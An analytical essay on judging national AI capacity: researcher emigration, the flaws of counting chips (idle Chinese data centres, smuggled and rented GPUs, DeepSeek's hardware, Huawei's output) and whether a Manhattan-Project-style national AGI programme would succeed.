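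Small countries, even rich ones, are more exposed to losing researchers. A separate MacroPolo analysis found that Singapore had lost 65 percent of its top AI researchers since 2019. The number of people was probably small, so a few moves could have changed the figure a lot. But even a few departures could matter, because a laboratory in a small country may depend on only a few people.

About 20 of the top researchers in MacroPolo's 2019 sample, or 3 percent, came from Iran, as many as from Israel, according to China Banking News. Yet Iran has no AI laboratory near the frontier. Emigration can't be the whole explanation, because sanctions on chips would have held Iran back even if all 20 had worked in Tehran.

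A small authoritarian state would also find it harder to use China's solution. If it relies on foreign experts, as the Gulf monarchies do, it can't confiscate their passports without scaring off future recruits. If it relies on its own citizens, it can keep them in the country, but it has few people to replace those who stop trying. Its ruler therefore has a stronger reason than China's leaders to leave researchers alone. China can probably treat some of its researchers badly for years before its models are noticeably worse as a result.

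## What goes wrong when AI capacity is judged by counting hardware?

Outsiders can count a country's AI hardware more easily than they can judge how good its researchers are or how freely they work. Chipmakers report their sales, satellites photograph data centers, and governments often announce how much they will spend. Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate each country's share of the world's AI chips. But these counts can overstate or understate a country's AI capacity. China's official totals include a lot of hardware that is little used, while some of its best laboratories have trained models on chips that no Chinese total includes.

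### From chips owned to useful compute

Chips differ in speed, so analysts usually convert them into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the method, which divides a chip's peak speed by that of the H100, an Nvidia chip first shipped in 2022. A chip half as fast counts as half an H100. Epoch AI uses the same measure but warns that it compares only theoretical performance, because it leaves out memory, software and the kind of work the chips do.

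A chip also does nothing until someone installs it and supplies power. In parts of China, connecting a data center to the grid can take longer than building it, according to Bloomberg research summarized by Inc. Russia. Training a large model requires fast connections between the chips. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, a badly connected cluster of 1,000 chips may do less than a well-tuned cluster of 200. Software has to divide the work among the chips and recover from faults. The owner also needs enough work to keep the chips busy and a team that can tell which experiments are worth running.

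The table follows two imaginary owners through these steps. The percentages are illustrative, and each is the share of the previous line that survives.

| Step | Owner A keeps | Chips left | Owner B keeps | Chips left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owned | – | 100,000 | – | 30,000 |
| Installed | 80% | 80,000 | 90% | 27,000 |
| Powered | 90% | 72,000 | 100% | 27,000 |
| Well connected | 75% | 54,000 | 90% | 24,300 |
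| Supported by software | 60% | 32,400 | 80% | 19,440 |
| Kept busy | 50% | 16,200 | 80% | 15,552 |
| Used well by the team | 50% | 8,100 | 75% | 11,664 |

Owner A has more than three times as many chips but gets less out of them, even though it never loses more than half at any step. In practice, the losses overlap because a good team also improves the software. Nobody can measure the last percentage precisely.

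### China's idle data centers

By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI data centers in use and nearly 400 more under construction or planned, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). A government research academy calculated that customers used 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025, or 36.8 percent. Researchers at the server maker Inspur put average use at about 30 percent.

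Local officials had reason to build anyway, because their targets reward investment, the number of server racks and theoretical computing power, according to Huxiu, while customers care about cost and whether the chips run. One county in Shandong planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan. In The Star's *Tech war* (2024), an HSBC analyst says that some government-backed centers sat idle because they were too small or too far from the biggest cities. A national policy of moving computing to the west, where electricity is cheap, added to the problem. Some western centers run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, against an official goal of more than 60 percent, according to The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*.

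These figures are weaker evidence about China's leading laboratories than they seem. A chip that runs all year supplies 8,760 hours, so about 430,000 chips could supply 3.8 billion chip-hours in a year. Yet suppliers shipped about four million AI chips in China in 2025 alone, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. The 36.8 percent figure therefore probably leaves out most of the country's chips, including many that belong to the big technology companies. Alibaba's chief executive says hardly any of his company's chips are idle. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, also describes a shortage of advanced chips alongside weaker ones that nobody wants.

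The most dramatic estimate is that up to 80 percent of capacity is idle. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (March 2025) relayed Chinese press reports that applied this figure to *newly built* computing resources. A later JPMorgan report said it might apply to all of China's data centers. Guancha objects that the broader figure lumps AI centers together with ordinary web hosting, and it distinguishes five kinds of utilization, which differ widely. At one center in western China, designed for 1,000 chips, less than half the racks were full and the installed servers ran at under 30 percent. An official could still list it as a thousand-chip center, even though it was using less than 15 percent of its planned capacity.

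Counts of electrical capacity often combine planned data centers with working ones. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts China's finished data centers at 24 gigawatts, with another 20 under construction or planned and 30 only announced, according to 世界新聞網. Huxiu's claim that capacity in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, has grown more than tenfold compares the 1.2 gigawatts running in 2025 with a total of 12.5 that includes projects still being planned.

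Sixth Tone argues that the idle data centers could be useful later, like the fiber-optic cable that telecom companies laid before anyone needed it. Some probably will be, but AI chips go out of date much faster than cable.

### Chips that the counts miss

Official figures also omit chips smuggled into China. CNAS (2025), a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024, though the true number could have been from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, about a third of China's compute.

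Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled to China in two ways. The first started with indictments and news reports alleging that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents had gone missing or been sent on to China, allowed for false allegations, and assumed that investigators catch between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling. It gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by their likely sales and gave a median of 700,000. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the combined range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

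Estimating the number of chips from electrical power adds another error. SemiAnalysis estimates that China has more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* gets its 1.5 million by dividing that power by 1,000 watts per chip, which leaves out the power used by the rest of the server and by cooling. If including them doubled the power per chip, the same estimate would mean 750,000 chips.

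Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* concludes that Chinese companies could be renting anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's compute.

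### The argument over DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek said it trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for $5.576 million. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. But SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's "Hopper" generation, which includes the H100 but also the H800 and H20, weaker versions made for China. The German technology site heise suggests that Wang may have confused the whole generation with its best-known chip.

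Several outlets, including TechSpot, then presented $1.6 billion as DeepSeek's true cost. That figure was SemiAnalysis's estimate for all the servers, whereas DeepSeek's $5.576 million covered a single training run. DeepSeek also shared machines with its parent, High-Flyer, so "access to" 50,000 chips doesn't mean it owned them or could use them all at once.

The dispute later shifted to which chips DeepSeek was using. In February 2026 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. The official wouldn't say how Washington knew (*China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

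In November the research group Unemployment Labs found evidence in Chinese AI models of which chips they were trained on. Before training, developers fill a model with random numbers. The pattern of these numbers depends partly on how many processing units the chip has, and traces of it survive training. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the number of units as 132 for Hopper and 148 or 152 for Blackwell. Barik's *Did China use export-banned Nvidia chips* reports that both versions of DeepSeek's V4 matched Blackwell, as did models from Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The method also identified the right hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. The group estimated that five of the Chinese training runs together needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, with a range of 7,000 to 22,000.

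This supports the official's claim about the type of chip but not about its location. The pattern shows only which hardware produced the starting numbers, and DeepSeek could have rented that hardware abroad, which was generally legal when V4 came out.

### Huawei's output

Forecasters badly underestimated how many Ascend AI chips Huawei would supply in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw American export controls, told Congress that year that China could make at most 200,000 (Zafar, *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*). Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* mentioned a reported target of 400,000. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* called 800,000, twice the highest public estimate, a "very aggressive" assumption. The market research firm IDC later counted about 812,000, according to The Decoder.

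Kessler may have meant chips made entirely in China. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* explains that Huawei depended that year on a stock of dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Forecasts also used different units. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported plans for up to a million dies in 2025, which could mean a million single-die chips or half a million 910C chips, which contain two dies each.

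The forecast that Huawei would trail Nvidia held up much better than the forecasts of how many chips Huawei would make. CFR calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2025. For 2026, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei would then make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, with less than 4 percent of the computing power.

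### Whose compute is it?

Even an accurate count can credit compute to the wrong country or company. Megaspeed is nominally Singaporean, but it keeps Nvidia chips in Malaysia and rents them to Chinese customers, including Alibaba. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. American authorities suspect the company of smuggling, though the gap doesn't prove that the missing chips reached China.

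Inspectors can also miscount. American prosecutors allege that smugglers sold about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Southeast Asian company and that at least $510 million worth went on to China. They say the smugglers fooled auditors by setting up substitute servers and moving the identification labels onto them.

State ownership doesn't show who uses the chips either. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports restricted chips on a state carrier's network, but a carrier may host machines for private customers. Location can also mislead. A count by territory would credit the UAE with the Stargate cluster in Abu Dhabi, although OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it, and Malaysia with the data centers in Johor, although about a third of the $49 billion invested there has Chinese backing, according to Huxiu.

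### Iraq's equipment and North Korea's bombs

Nuclear analysts also judged programs by their equipment, which is why many thought Saddam's Iraq was close to a bomb. Hymans told Keck in 2012 that Washington had been overestimating North Korea since the early 1990s, and out of fear had given aid that may have kept the regime alive. He thought North Korea had shown only a "bare minimum, non-weaponized" ability to cause a nuclear explosion.

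North Korea then carried out four more nuclear tests by September 2017, the last of them far more powerful than the others. It also tested missiles that could reach the United States, and outside estimates now put its arsenal at dozens of warheads. Hymans may have been right about what it had in 2012, but poor management only slowed the program, and anyone who expected that to keep the arsenal small would have been badly wrong. Analysts could make the same mistake about China if they took empty data centers in Guizhou as a sign that Alibaba or DeepSeek was weak.

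### Better indicators

Some people in the industry now want to measure the work that hardware does instead of counting machines. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, proposes tracking how many chips are installed, how many have been taken by customers, and how many are steadily doing productive work. He would also count the days from signing a contract to running the first task reliably.

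Independent tests of finished models are probably the best single indicator of AI capacity. They placed Chinese laboratories within months of the frontier even though China was short of advanced chips, and they would have shown that the Gulf's models were weak despite the region's money. But a test measures a model trained months ago, and it can overstate the ability of a laboratory that started from another company's model, as Yandex did.

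Judging by staff experience would have raised doubts about the Gulf's laboratories, since several of the people behind Falcon soon left. But it would have led observers to underrate DeepSeek in 2023, when Liang was hiring mostly recent graduates.

Utilization rates reveal idle data centers but are easy to manipulate. Beijing wants every center to reach 60 percent, so operators have a reason to fill their machines with pointless work. Governments also subsidize customers with vouchers and cheap electricity, which raises use without showing that anyone would pay the full price.

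Measuring the time from announcement to operation would have cast doubt on HSMC, the Wuhan chip factory that produced nothing in more than three years. The first fifth of Stargate UAE has taken about a year and a half. Such delays matter because Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so a data center that opens eighteen months late adds only a quarter of the share of the world's new capacity that it would have added on time. But this measure would miss a laboratory like DeepSeek, which became strong without announcing any plans. It would also have made Japan's Fifth Generation project look successful, since the project mostly kept to its schedule but built machines that few people wanted.

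### When counting chips works

Compute predicts AI capacity much better when a laboratory already has good engineers, working software and plenty of experiments to run. Doubling the chips then roughly doubles the useful compute, but a country without such a laboratory may get little from extra chips.

Chinese companies act as though compute matters a great deal. The fingerprints suggest that several of them moved to Blackwell chips during 2026, despite American restrictions and Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 with far less compute, but it had an existing model to follow.

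Even an accurate count of a country's chips can overstate what its best laboratory can do. Epoch AI argued in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead* that Huawei's chips were spread among too many developers for any of them to train models at frontier scale. It would be more useful to count the good chips that one capable laboratory can use at the same time.

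## Would a national AGI project repeat the Manhattan Project's success?

A national AGI project would put much of a country's compute and many of its best researchers into one government-led program. Its American supporters often cite the Manhattan Project, which built a bomb in three years. But the United States had no private bomb industry in 1942, whereas several American companies were building the world's best AI models by late 2026. To be worth the disruption, a government project would have to do better than those companies would have done without it.

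### How Groves ran the bomb project

The US government's first effort to build an atomic bomb was slow and poorly funded. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recounts it in *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. After Albert Einstein wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939, an advisory committee on uranium took months to give the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000. In 1941 the committee spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was possible. The full-scale effort began only that December.

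In September 1942 the army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the construction of the Pentagon, in charge of the Manhattan Project. Within days he secured the site at Oak Ridge and the right to use the highest wartime priority rating, AAA, which put his orders ahead of other war work. He answered to a small committee of senior officials and could make large decisions quickly.

Groves left most of the construction to industry. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California held the contract for Los Alamos. These contractors were independent enough to disagree with the physicists. For the first Hanford reactor, DuPont's engineers insisted on room for about a third more uranium tubes than the physicists had planned, and some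 physicists resented the delay. The reactor started in September 1944 but soon shut down because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing too many neutrons. The extra tubes gave it enough uranium to keep running.

Groves chose Robert Oppenheimer to direct Los Alamos even though Oppenheimer had never run a large organization and security officers distrusted his left-wing friends. The army first planned to make the scientists officers. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists whom Oppenheimer wanted to recruit, objected that they would lose their scientific independence, and the laboratory stayed civilian.

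The two men also disagreed about secrecy. Groves wanted people to know only what their own jobs required, while Oppenheimer wanted his scientists to discuss the whole problem and held a weekly colloquium for them. Groves tolerated this at Los Alamos but not elsewhere. At Oak Ridge, the staff didn't know enough about enriched uranium to see that storing too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. Oppenheimer sent the physicist Richard Feynman to explain the danger, and the plant changed its procedures.

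Groves also paid for several technical routes at once, because nobody knew which would work. Oak Ridge enriched uranium by the electromagnetic method and by gaseous diffusion, and in 1944 Groves added a third process that used heat. None was good enough alone, so the engineers fed the output of one into another. Hanford made plutonium in case uranium failed. Since 1943, a small group at Los Alamos had studied implosion, which squeezes plutonium with explosives, so the laboratory had an alternative when the main plutonium design failed in July 1944.

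We can't tell from one success which of these features mattered most, and the war supplied money and urgency that no manager could have created. But in the cases of the extra tubes and the implosion group, independent engineers or a second route prevented a long delay. In early 1944 Groves overruled Harold Urey, the Nobel laureate in charge of the research, and ordered a new type of filter for the gaseous diffusion plant, which worked. Hussein Kamel also overruled his experts, but Groves had competent engineering advisers who could safely tell him he was wrong.

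### Proposals for an AGI project

Aschenbrenner expects the American government to run "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for an enormous computing cluster. He thinks the government could work with the AI companies as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or form a joint venture with them, without having to nationalize them. He presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also thinks it is the only sane option, because startups can't protect technology this dangerous from spies and no chief executive should command it alone.

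The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar idea the first of its ten key recommendations in November 2024. Its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved, calls for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the modern counterpart of Groves's AAA. The recommendation doesn't specify who would run the program, whether the companies would merge, or how to choose between technical approaches, though these decisions mattered a great deal in the Manhattan Project.

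*Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) favors the Apollo program as a model. Chessen is a former diplomat at the research organization RAND, and Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They argue that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI, concentrate power and provoke a race with China that the United States might lose, since China is good at building power plants and data centers quickly. They want an open, civilian program that spreads AI through the economy, funds research that companies neglect and expands the energy supply. The program would also build shared datasets, study safety and pursue diplomacy with Beijing.

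Most of this would help Americans use AI rather than build AGI, so it doesn't really compete with Aschenbrenner's plan. Their worry about Chinese construction also looks overstated now that so many of China's government-backed data centers are idle. But paying for alternatives to the transformer could help the country avoid MITI's mistake with the Fifth Generation project, in which one institute spent a decade on one approach.

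Other proposals put safety before winning. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Everyone else would face a limit on training compute. In 2017 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a "CERN for AI," after the European physics laboratory whose member states share its costs and publish its results. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, has also used CERN as a model for shared AI computing centers in Europe, though these would mainly supply compute to companies and researchers.

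Some people want state ownership for reasons that have little to do with speed. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs shouldn't own a technology comparable to a weapon of mass destruction. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) considers government shareholdings as a way to spread AI's profits across society. A government could hold such shares without changing the laboratories.

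### How much would pooling the chips gain?

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, July 2025) estimates how large a training run an American project could manage if the government pooled the companies' chips and spent as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. Apollo's share was 0.8 percent of GDP, twice the Manhattan Project's. Spending 0.8 percent today would come to about $244 billion a year.

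Their first method assumes spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent going to hardware and a 30 percent yearly gain in computation per dollar. A 100-day training run would then use about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Their second method extends the trend in Nvidia's American sales, which gives 27 million H100-equivalents and around 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settle on 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, which is about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and about two years ahead of the existing trend.

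That is better read as an upper limit than as a forecast. Berg and Ho note that a large jump in scale requires smaller trial runs, which take time, and that a war over Taiwan could interrupt the supply of chips. Their power estimate of 7.4 gigawatts also looks low. It assumes that the chips run at 40 percent utilization, but a chip doing 40 percent of its maximum work can still draw most of its maximum power. At full power, the cluster would need about 18 gigawatts, roughly twice the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants that they found scheduled for 2027.

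By late 2026 the date looked unrealistic too, because the project had not begun and xAI's site near Memphis had less than a fifth of the power in Berg and Ho's estimate. But the budget no longer looks extraordinary, because several technology companies each invest more than $80 billion a year, and three or four of them together already spend about what Berg and Ho imagined for the whole project. The government's main contribution would therefore be to put the chips in one place. Berg and Ho calculate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute, which they think would bring progress forward by about a year.

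A year could matter a great deal in a close race, but pooling the chips would leave the country with fewer independent attempts at the problem. Groves could fund several routes because each needed its own plant and he had money for all of them. An AGI project could also run several teams, but every chip it gave to a second team would shrink the largest run, and a larger run was the reason for pooling the chips. If the managers chose one design and it disappointed, no American rival would be ready to overtake them the way Zhipu and Moonshot overtook DeepSeek on some tests.

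A national AGI project could keep some competition by borrowing from CERN, where two separate teams built different detectors, ATLAS and CMS, on the same particle collider. In 2012 both found evidence of the Higgs boson. An AI project could similarly give two teams equal shares of one cluster and let each test the other's models, though both would still depend on the same managers for compute.

### What Washington has set up

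The Genesis Mission, which President Donald Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, has a different purpose from the Manhattan Project, to which it is often compared. The Department of Energy leads it and aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year, including a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures for training models, and software to run particle accelerators. The 12 larger awards announced in October total $159 million, or about $13 million each.

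That is far too little to train a frontier model, which Genesis isn't trying to do. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help. DeepSeek's second funding round raised about twice as much as these commitments combined. Both chambers of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft allowed about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Congress had not passed a final budget by late November. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, said it was limited by funding.

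Genesis does have some of the features that helped earlier projects. MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* says that the teams came from more than 5,000 proposals and that they typically keep ownership of their inventions, while the government gets the right to use them. With nearly 300 projects, a few bad choices won't make the program fail. Its weakness is its goal. There is no agreed way to measure the productivity of a trillion dollars of annual research, so officials could claim success in 2035 without falsifying anything.

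The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, 2026, is a committee that advises him on AI policy. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as the official term for AI a few days earlier. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead the group and that it will consult AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and others. According to Hindustan Times, it has 120 days to report on risks to power grids, banks and water supplies, on standards for advanced models, and on the dangers of overregulation. It may also recommend requiring AI laboratories to report security breaches to the government. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force cannot replace enforceable rules.

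The Justice Department has since set up its own task force to coordinate prosecutions. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes it as the department's main point of contact with the Force. None of these bodies trains frontier models, so at the end of 2026 the United States had several programs but no government AGI laboratory whose management anyone could judge.

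### Who would be in charge?

Hymans's theory gives some reason for optimism about an American project, because leaders find it harder to interfere with scientists in a legal-rational state. But American officials have put pressure on scientists and companies. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after he opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. His old political associations were part of the case against him, though Groves had known about many of them when he hired Oppenheimer. His protection had depended on Groves and on the war, much as the protection of China's bomb scientists depended on General Nie.

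The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 is the closest AI example. Anthropic had a defense contract worth up to $200 million, under terms that ruled out using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow any lawful use. Officials threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, which could cut it off from other defense contractors, or to compel its cooperation under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. Anthropic refused. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and applied the supply chain label, but it did not invoke the act. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

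The argument was about how the military could use a finished model, so it resembles Beijing's disputes with Didi or Manus more than Kamel's orders to his engineers. Supporters of the Pentagon's position could also argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses its tools. But if officials had used the act to make Anthropic retrain Claude without certain refusals, they might have been interfering in technical work.

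Several of the plans for a national project already rely on the same law. The Commission's DX rating is based on it, and Berg and Ho suggest using it to speed up orders for power plants and even requisition electricity. Giving a project's orders priority under this law would repeat what Groves did with his AAA rating. It would be much closer to the political control that Hymans warns about if the government used the law to tell a laboratory what its model must do.

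Anthropic could say no partly because it had other customers and could go to court. A company inside a national project would probably earn much of its income from the government, and its competitors might be inside the project too. Contracts that leave the companies in charge of technical decisions, as DuPont was at Hanford, would help, and they would help more if the companies kept enough civilian business to be able to leave the project. Aschenbrenner expects private firms to sell civilian applications, as Boeing sold airliners after building bombers, but only after the initial danger has passed.

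The choice of leader also matters. Groves was a career engineer, and his superiors judged him mainly by whether he delivered. Clayton, a lawyer who once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, is a reasonable choice to coordinate agencies, and he has pointed to financial regulation as a model for governing AI. But presidents might treat the director of an AGI laboratory as another political appointee and replace them after each election. A large training program that changed its managers and priorities every four years could lose much of the advantage it gained from pooling chips.

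### Who could work there?

The Manhattan Project relied heavily on foreign scientists. Fermi was still an Italian citizen when his team achieved the first controlled chain reaction in December 1942, and a group of British scientists worked at Los Alamos. It would be harder for a secret AGI project to employ foreigners because American security clearances normally require citizenship. By MacroPolo's count, more than a third of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Some have since become citizens, but a strict citizenship rule could exclude many of the rest, along with researchers from India, Europe and elsewhere.

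Officials could make exceptions, as Groves did, but exceptions can let in spies such as Klaus Fuchs, who came to Los Alamos with the British. Theft would do more damage to an AI project than it did to the Manhattan Project. Thieves with enough chips could use stolen model weights almost at once, while the Soviets still needed years of work to build a bomb with Fuchs's information.

Security is the best argument for a government project. Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company could withstand a determined effort by Chinese intelligence, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing model weights from American companies. But Wiblin's remedy is a law requiring companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models. Under such a law, the government could provide counterintelligence and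 guards without merging the laboratories. Merging them would leave fewer places to protect, but a single theft would then give away the country's most advanced work.

Aschenbrenner admits that real security would be invasive. He expects researchers to face extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in secure rooms, and have "reduced freedom to leave." That last condition would bring an American project closer to China's travel controls. It might keep the researchers who had already joined, but it would give other ambitious researchers a reason not to join or to take a job in London or Toronto instead.

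AI researchers might also earn much less on a national project. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at about $200,000 a year, while the best-paid AI researchers earn millions. This problem is easier to solve, because a contractor can pay more than a government agency, and contractors have always run Los Alamos.

Money might not be enough if researchers disliked the project's purpose. Many of the bomb's scientists had fled Hitler and feared that Germany would build one first. Joseph Rotblat, who left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that the Germans had no serious bomb project, seems to have been the only scientist to resign for reasons of conscience. AI researchers disagree much more about whether anyone should race to AGI. A government would find it hard to create commitment, the third ingredient of Hymans's professional autonomy, by merging companies whose employees had chosen to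 work for rival organizations.

### Would one project be safer?

Aschenbrenner argues that companies racing one another can't stop for three months to investigate a worrying test result, while a single project with a comfortable lead could "spend some of our lead" on safety. MAGIC's supporters go further and want to remove competition everywhere. Aschenbrenner's reasoning is sound, but a single American project would stop only American companies from racing one another. If Beijing responded with a national project of its own, both governments might feel more pressure to hurry, which is why Chessen and Martell want the American effort to look peaceful and open.

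A single project would also have to notice its own mistakes, and if it were classified it would lose most outside testing. At Oak Ridge, secrecy kept even workers who handled a dangerous material from understanding it. An independent group with clearances and access to the training records would reduce this problem. It would have to be free to deliver bad news and report to someone other than the project's director, perhaps to Congress. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would handle safety competently, but he thinks startups would handle it worse.

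Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, questions whether nuclear weapons are a good guide to AI policy, though officials like the comparison and Energy Secretary Chris Wright has called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." Gibbons thinks the analogy is useful for showing how dangerous it is to give one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. But unlike a launch, which does its damage directly, a released model does harm later, when people use it for cyberattacks, biological weapons or fraud. Nuclear policy also has no equivalent of releasing a powerful tool for the public to use and improve.

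Her objection weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that AGI needs a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. Even if the government controlled who trains the most powerful model and moved the laboratories to a secure site, it would still have to decide which companies, hospitals and foreign allies may use the model, and how to prevent misuse of weaker models that are already public.

The military was the atomic bomb's only customer, and a test in the desert could show whether the bomb worked. AI developers learn a great deal from the millions of people who use their models for work nobody at the laboratory had thought of, and who complain or switch to a competitor when a model fails. A national project that kept its best model secret would lose most of that information and perform worse as a result, even with a manager as capable as Groves.
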